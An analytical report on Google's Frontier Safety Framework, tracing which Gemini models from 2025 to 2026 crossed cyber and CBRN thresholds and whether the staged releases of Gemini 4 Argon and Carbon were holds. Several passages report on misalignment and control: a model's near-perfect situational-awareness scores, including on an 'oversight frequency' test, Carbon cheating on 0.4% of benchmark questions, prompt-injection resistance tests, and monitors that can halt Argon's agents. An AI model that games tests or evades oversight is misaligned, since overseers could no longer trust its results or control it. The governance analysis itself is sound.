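At least four Gemini models have crossed an alert threshold since the spring of 2025, and Google released all of them. A fifth, Gemini 4 Argon, may have reached two CCLs. Google gave it to vetted security teams first and opened it to the public 13 days after announcing it. It released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in the same way. These two staged releases are the closest Google is publicly known to have come to a hold.

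| Model | Framework version | Threshold | Google's response | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 2.0 | Alert threshold for cyber | More frequent tests and faster work on mitigations | Public |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 2.0 | Alert threshold for CBRN | Mitigations | Paying subscribers |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3.0 | Alert threshold for cyber | Harder tests and mitigations | Public |
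| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 3.0 | Alert threshold for cyber | Additional tests and continued mitigations | Public |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 3.1 | Biological and cyber CCLs not ruled out | Safety cases and a staged release | Vetted defenders, then the public |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) | 3.1 | Stronger than Argon in Google's cyber tests | A staged release | Vetted defenders, then the public |

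### Two alerts under the hold clause

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, seven weeks after publishing version 2.0 of the framework. The model crossed the alert threshold for cyber but did not reach any CCL. Google thought a revision in the following months might reach the cyber CCL, so its response plan was to test more often and speed up its work on mitigations.

The hold clause was in force at the time, so Google could have included a hold in the plan, but it evidently saw no need for one while the model was below the CCL. The stricter clause in version 1.0 would probably not have changed this, because more frequent testing would have counted as one of the alternatives to a hold that the clause allowed. The two clauses would have led to different results only if a later model had come close to the CCL before its safeguards were finished.

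The public learned about the alert only after the release. On 9 April, Fortune reported that Google had launched the model without a model card, in which a developer summarises a model's safety tests. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming.

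Google then published a six-page model card. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called its information about the safety tests "meager", according to Fortune. Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a more detailed technical report once the final version was fully available. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes this as the company's normal practice and promises one detailed report per model family, after general availability.

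Google's defence rests on the difference between a preview and a finished product. A criminal can misuse a preview just as well as a finished model, though the distinction is reasonable for software that might crash. The fullest evidence also comes last, when the model already has many users. This does not show that Google skipped any tests, but nobody outside the company could have argued for a hold before the launch, because they did not know that there had been an alert.

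Outside reviewers could not tell whether a safety case that Google DeepMind had published informed its decision to release Gemini 2.5, even after reading it alongside the framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit about the structure of its argument, its dependence on test results and some of the ways it might be wrong. Version 2.0 of the framework didn't require a safety case for a model below the CCLs, so Google may not have used one for that decision. A safety case can hold back a release only if someone who could refuse the release reads it before deciding, whereas one written afterwards can only explain the choice, however well argued it is.

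The second alert concerned CBRN threats. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day the company began offering Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan. Deep Think gives a model more computation per question so it can follow several lines of reasoning before answering. Deep Think crossed the alert threshold, and Google released it with mitigations. The high price limited the number of users but, unlike a background check, did nothing to keep out malicious users who could pay.

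Google removed the hold clause seven weeks later. By then the clause had applied to two alerts, and neither had led to a hold. This may have made the clause look unnecessary, though Google has never said so.

### When the alert stays on

Gemini 3 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold in November 2025, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, crossed it three months later. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports that the company ran additional cyber tests on the new model, with and without Deep Think, because earlier models had crossed the threshold. The new model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still did not give attackers enough help to reach the CCL.

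Deep Think did not make the model more dangerous. When the cost of the extra computation is counted, the model performed considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. A wealthy attacker might not care about that cost, but Google DeepMind also found no sign of higher capability when it let Deep Think use a great deal of computation.

When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cyber alert had been on for about 11 months, but neither that model nor Gemini 3 Pro had reached the CCL. A cautious warning will often come too early, so this isn't a fault. But Google was no longer learning anything new about each model from the alert, and its main practical effect was another set of tests. Two months after the release, version 3.1 of the framework allowed Google to move a threshold that a model had crossed too soon.

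In the other domains, the model stayed below the alert thresholds, sometimes with striking results:

- **AI research.** On RE-Bench, the set of research engineering tasks, it scored 1.27 on a scale that compares models with human solutions, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, whereas the human reference solution took 94.
- **Misalignment.** It succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model could solve consistently. One of them is called "oversight frequency". Its results on other tests were uneven, so Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the threshold.
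- **Manipulation.** It was more effective at changing people's beliefs than a comparison without AI, with a maximum odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.

The RE-Bench score shows how much an alert depends on where Google sets the threshold. Many people would think a model that beats the human solutions on average warrants a warning. Google DeepMind has a reason to disagree, since the tasks are a small part of what researchers do, but the card doesn't give the score that would have triggered the alert, so readers can't tell whether 1.27 was close to it.

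Requiring consistent performance across the misalignment tests makes sense if a model needs all the tested skills at once to escape oversight. But if it needs only a few, near-perfect results on three tests matter more than failures on the rest. The misalignment levels in version 3.0 were only illustrative, so a different verdict on misalignment would not have triggered any condition on release or training.

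Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro through its consumer app, cloud service and developer tools, without a restricted stage like the one it used for Argon seven months later.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google prepared for Argon's release by setting up the Fairwind Program, a separate channel for people who defend computer systems. The program opened on 3 September 2026 with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and soon had more than 650 member organisations, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that Google began giving members Argon on 30 September. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach".

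Argon reportedly solved all 12 simulated attack scenarios, compared with five for the previous generation of Gemini. Google reportedly could not rule out that the model had reached the CCLs for biological threats and cyber. Google wrote safety cases for both and judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

Google deserves some credit for acting when it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, without waiting to confirm that it had. Caution is sensible after a perfect score, because the test can't show how far the model's abilities go beyond it.

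#### How much warning Google had

For cyber, about 18 months passed between the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model past the alert threshold, and the announcement of Argon. The alert therefore gave more warning than the 12 months assumed in the earlier example of a sixfold buffer. Yet when Google announced Argon, it was still strengthening its safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse and adjusting its guardrails in response to early testers, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026).

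"Still strengthening" could describe safeguards that were already adequate, since developers never finish improving them. It could also mean that Google was not ready for a public release a year and a half after its first alert, in which case more time would not have been enough without an earlier decision about what to build.

The CBRN warning was less straightforward. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold, and about seven months later Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the biological CCL. If Google's safety buffer worked as intended, a test between February and September, perhaps on an intermediate model or an early version of Argon, should have set off an alert.

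Deep Think had set off an alert in August 2025, 14 months before Argon. Google then recalibrated its CBRN assessment, and Gemini 3 Pro fell below the new threshold. With hindsight, the older, more cautious threshold gave the better warning. The change may have done little harm, because Google continued its CBRN mitigations even for models below the threshold. It still illustrates the risk of letting a company decide that an alert was premature.

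#### A version without guardrails

Google gave Fairwind members and its own teams a version of Argon without cyber guardrails, Zorz reported. Defenders often have to write code that exploits a flaw to find out whether it is dangerous, and a model that refuses to do this isn't much use to them. But the first people outside Google to use Argon therefore had the more dangerous version, and Google had to rely on controlling who got access.

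Cornelißen (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, describes the programme as open to governments, national cyber authorities, large technology platforms and operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and power companies. Applicants go through a background check. Only their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams may use the model, and they must use phishing-resistant logins. They must also log their use of the model and may not pass on their access.

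These measures address the main weakness of a trusted group, which is that its members may be careless or have their accounts stolen. They matter because the group is large. As an illustration, not an estimate, if all 650 organisations had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of an account before the public release, the chance of at least one loss would be about 48%. A stolen account is much less harmful than stolen weights, because Google can close the account as soon as it notices the theft.

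Under version 3.1 of the framework, giving Argon to Fairwind members counts as an external deployment. So if Google was treating the model as having reached a CCL, its governance function had to accept the residual risk before 30 September, not just before the public release.

#### Use inside the company

Google had been using Argon for some time before the defenders got it. According to Riley, thousands of employees already worked with it, and its agents had freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across the company's data centres. Other agents were rewriting old code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. This code included more than 800,000 lines at the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system.

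A hold on the public release would not have affected any of this work. The work is also close to what version 3.1 calls high-risk internal work, since an agent that rewrites the core of an operating system could introduce a flaw that nobody notices for years. Zorz reported that Google audited the rewrites, tested them in emulation and reviewed them before using them in production. Google also ran monitors that checked the model's reasoning and actions and could stop it. The work may also have needed the governance function's approval, depending partly on what Google found about the model's abilities in AI research and in evading oversight.

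#### The public release

On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access to the model for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Google had said in September that paying API customers and subscribers to its top consumer plan would get access first. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), also published on 13 October, presented the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

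Google documented Argon much faster than it had documented its models in 2025. Its safety report on Argon dates from October, the month of the public release, and covers far more than the six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report has separate sections on the Fairwind Program, on controlling the model if it misbehaves, and on how severe a successful jailbreak would be. However, none of the five main headings in its chapter on safety and security mitigations is about protecting the weights from theft, which is the subject of the framework's only condition for further development.

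### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Carbon on 28 October, 15 days after opening Argon to the public. *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Fairwind participants would get it later that week. According to Cornelißen, everyone else would get it "as soon as possible", with no date given. On 10 November, Google opened Carbon to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers, the same four groups as Argon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

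Carbon is better than Argon at the skills that made Argon a concern. It set a record on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding weak points in complex software, and Deutscher reported that it was also better at patching the flaws it found. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), it scored 71% without guardrails on CWE-bench, which tests the repair of security flaws, compared with 68% for Argon. Patching is a defensive skill, but it requires understanding the flaw. If Google could not rule out the cyber CCL for Argon, it would need an unusual argument to rule it out for Carbon.

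Some of Google's results, however, suggest a lower risk of misalignment. Deutscher wrote that internal teams using Carbon in live coding environments reported nearly 80% fewer misalignment alerts. The model tried to cheat on 0.4% of the questions in a coding benchmark and never succeeded, and it blocked every simulated attempt to hijack it through instructions hidden in other material. These results are encouraging for someone deciding whether to use the model inside a company, but they provide little evidence about misuse, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a criminal who gets past the safeguards.

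If both models came mainly from the same original training run, Google could have started with the lighter check for Carbon. But Carbon's cyber results look like a good reason to repeat the full assessment.

### Whether the staged releases were holds

Argon's first 13 days fit part of the definition of a hold. Google kept the model from the general public, citing safety, while it worked on safeguards. Under version 2.0, Google could reasonably have described this as putting general release on hold.

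On the other hand, Google announced the staged release as a launch plan, including prices and an order of access. A hold ordinarily interrupts something. If Google had always planned to give defenders access first and the public access two weeks later, safeguards did not delay anything, even if they were the reason for the original plan.

Commercial motives could also explain much of the plan. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Riley reported that Argon beat rival models on most of the benchmarks in Google's announcement. Announcing early let Google claim the lead before it could serve everyone. Starting the wider release with paying customers also looks more like a way to ration computing capacity than a safety measure, although paying users are easier to identify.

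Google announced both models on a Wednesday and opened both to the public 13 days later, on a Tuesday. If it had been waiting for safeguards to pass a test, the work on two different models probably would not have taken exactly the same time. A standard launch calendar or a fixed-length review would explain the identical timing better, and Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. But two launches are not much evidence, and a company can plan a date in advance and still be willing to miss it.

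The best evidence would be the date on which the governance function approved the public release. If it approved both stages before 30 September, the 13-day wait was a product decision or a precaution beyond what the framework required. If it approved only the release to defenders and asked for stronger safeguards before going further, the wait was a hold under the framework. Test results from the start and end of the period would also help. For example, if jailbreaks succeeded in 5% of attempts on 30 September and 0.5% on 13 October, with a limit of 1% set beforehand, that would be strong evidence of a hold. If the rate was 0.5% on both dates, Google was waiting for some other reason.

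If an earlier launch schedule showed that Google had planned a public release for 30 September and then moved it to October, the delay would be a hold, whatever the company called it.

Based on public information, "restriction" is the most accurate word, because it describes what happened to users without assuming why Google chose the date. Limiting access can be useful even when it isn't a hold, because it gives defenders a chance to repair flaws before attackers can try the model. That head start was short, though. If organisations find a set of flaws on the first day and fix them at a steady rate, taking 30 days on average, they will have fixed only about 35% after 13 days. The safeguards on the public version then have to stop attackers from using the model to exploit the rest.

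### Whether Google has paused anything

There appears to be no public record of Google pausing a model's training under the framework, or of it cancelling or postponing a release and naming the framework as the reason. The alerts in 2025 and early 2026 led to tests and mitigations, and the possible CCLs in the autumn led to safety cases and restricted access.

For the models before Argon, this is roughly what one would expect from a working framework. Google assessed that none of them had reached a CCL, so a hold would have made sense only if Google had expected a model to reach one before its safeguards were ready.

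Argon is a harder case because the preparation time may have run out. The timing of Carbon suggests that Google kept developing its models anyway. Google announced Carbon 15 days after Argon's public release, which is too little time to train and test a frontier model, so work on Carbon must have been under way while Google was still strengthening Argon's safeguards. Google could have paused that work briefly, but a long pause is unlikely.

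This was probably within the rules, because the framework's condition for further development concerns only the security of the model weights. Evidence of how and when Google judged that security would be a better guide to its willingness to hold development than either launch date.
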